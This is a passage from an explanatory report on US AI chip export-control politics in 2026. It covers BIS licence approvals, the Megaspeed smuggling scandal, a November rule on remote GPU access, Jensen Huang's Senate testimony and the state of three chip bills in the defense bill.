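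By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report. These included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31 percent of the approved chips. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military, the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

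These were approvals rather than deliveries, and BIS had turned down or not yet granted about three-quarters of what the companies wanted. A BIS spokesperson said the January rule imposed "significant" extra security requirements. Still, the approved chips would have had roughly 11 times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. The report therefore helped the case for letting Congress review licences, regardless of what had happened at Megaspeed.

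The affair strengthened the case for the Chip Security Act, because a location check might have revealed missing Megaspeed chips. It did not do the same for a ban on selling Blackwells to China, since such sales were already forbidden when the chips allegedly reached Shanghai. Banks's argument for the ban depends on what China would do with chips it bought legally, and the scandal produced little new evidence on that.

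The scandal also can't explain everything that happened in 2026. The House committee had approved the bills by July, and the Senate's managers had agreed to carry them four months before Huang resigned. The scandal probably mattered most at the end, by making it politically risky for any Republican leader to remove the measures quietly at Nvidia's request.

### The November rule on remote access

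Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. Because a chip rented this way never enters China, the Commerce Department based its new rule on the data center that houses the chip.

The interim final rule took effect on November 19, though BIS can revise it later in response to comments. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For example, a cloud company in Malaysia that rented most of a new Blackwell cluster to a Chinese laboratory would need BIS's permission for the chips, even if it owned them and never moved them.

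The word "significant" presumably exempts small rentals, so a Chinese startup could still hire a few GPUs by the hour. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the rule targets large clusters that Chinese companies could use to train advanced models. It also reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, although Commerce issued the rule. That is unusual for a rule in Commerce's own field, and it fits reports of a rift in the cabinet. An Axios report relayed by the Washington Examiner said Lutnick had been the only cabinet member to resist a crackdown on shipping restricted Nvidia chips through third countries to Chinese AI companies.

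Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule might not end all remote access, since BIS can grant licences and small rentals may continue.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has its own provisions on remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supports. They would make the policy harder to reverse, because an administration can withdraw an interim rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. They would also cover rentals, which location checks can't detect.

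Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the rule was enough. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC on November 20, and remote access had been "curtailed". He was answering a question about older chips such as the H200, so his view conflicts with giving Congress a say over H200 licences, but not with a ban on Blackwell sales, which the administration already refused to allow. He had also criticized Commerce's enforcement, accusing Lutnick of failing to stop China from obtaining Nvidia chips, and that complaint could be an argument for the Chip Security Act.

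### Did Huang come to support the bills?

One of the three principles in Huang's written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 matched the aim of the GAIN AI Act. He wrote that America should always have "access to the most advanced chips first" and be able to get more of them than any other country. Banks asked how Huang could say this after Nvidia had fought his bill. "And now you're saying you're for it?" he said, reminding Huang that he had called the bill harmful to the United States. Huang answered that he didn't recall saying so and didn't know the details of the bill.

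He misremembered, as he had made the remark to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier. But he can agree that Americans should come first without supporting the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia could decide for itself under his principle whether American customers had enough chips, while the bill could have blocked a sale to China because of a single late American order.

In his statement, Huang takes no position on any of the three bills before Congress. He says that the government sets policy and that Nvidia must comply "whatever the policy outcome". He also holds as a principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, which is still an argument for exporting widely. The day before the hearing, ABC News described him as "standing firm" on selling chips to China.

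Nvidia had moved much further on tracking, which it now required of some foreign customers. Huang also told the committee that Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer role and a vice president of global intelligence role, and that its board had formed a committee on national security and export controls. He admitted that he had not clearly seen "NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" until recently. These changes weaken the company's technical case against the Chip Security Act, though Nvidia could still argue that its own program makes a law unnecessary.

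Banks was not persuaded. In an interview that evening, which PBS headlined *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), he accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings. Huang told the senators he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also could not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling. If his recollection is right, it reflects badly on the government too, because BIS had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024.

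### The position on December 3 and 4

Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened the hearing. Politico, quoted by Political Wire, called it a "significant endorsement". In his opening statement he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix). The more important news, that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, still rested on Al-Eqtisadiah's unnamed sources. Those sources expected negotiators to publish the defense bill within days.

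| | GAIN AI Act, early December 2025 | Three chip bills, December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approval | None | House Foreign Affairs approved versions of all three |
| Senate | Passed the act in its defense bill | Managers' amendment was to include all three |
| House defense bill | Left the act out | Probably left them out |
| Leaders of both chambers | Did not keep it | Reportedly agreed to include all three |
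| White House | Lobbied against the act | Bessent opposed more limits on older chips; Trump had not taken a public position |

As of December 4, negotiators had not released the text and neither chamber had voted on it. Al-Eqtisadiah's description of the Chip Security Act suggests that the House committee's compromise was still in place, under which Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Warren told reporters before the hearing that every exported chip should carry a tag showing which country it had reached, but the compromise would let Commerce accept inventory monitoring instead. The earliest deadlines will depend on the final text, which may include the expert consultation that Huizenga proposed in June.

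Trump had said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips, but he had not said whether he would accept a law that took the decision away from him. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), also from early December, suggests that Congress was still waiting for an answer. His silence left open the possibility of a late campaign like the one that defeated the GAIN AI Act.

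Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. He told Marketplace that he expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress gained more control over exports. He had no obvious reason to play down the measures' chances, but he seems to have spoken before news of Scott's approval spread, so the odds were probably better by that afternoon.

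Lawmakers also wanted answers from Lutnick, whose Commerce Department would have to carry out these measures. After questioning Huang for almost four hours, the Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on December 17. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said that Lutnick's reluctance had led to "two more holds", meaning that Tillis would delay two more nominees for Commerce posts. Lutnick wrote on X that he would appear. By that date, Congress may already have voted to give his department a year to decide how exporters must account for their chips.
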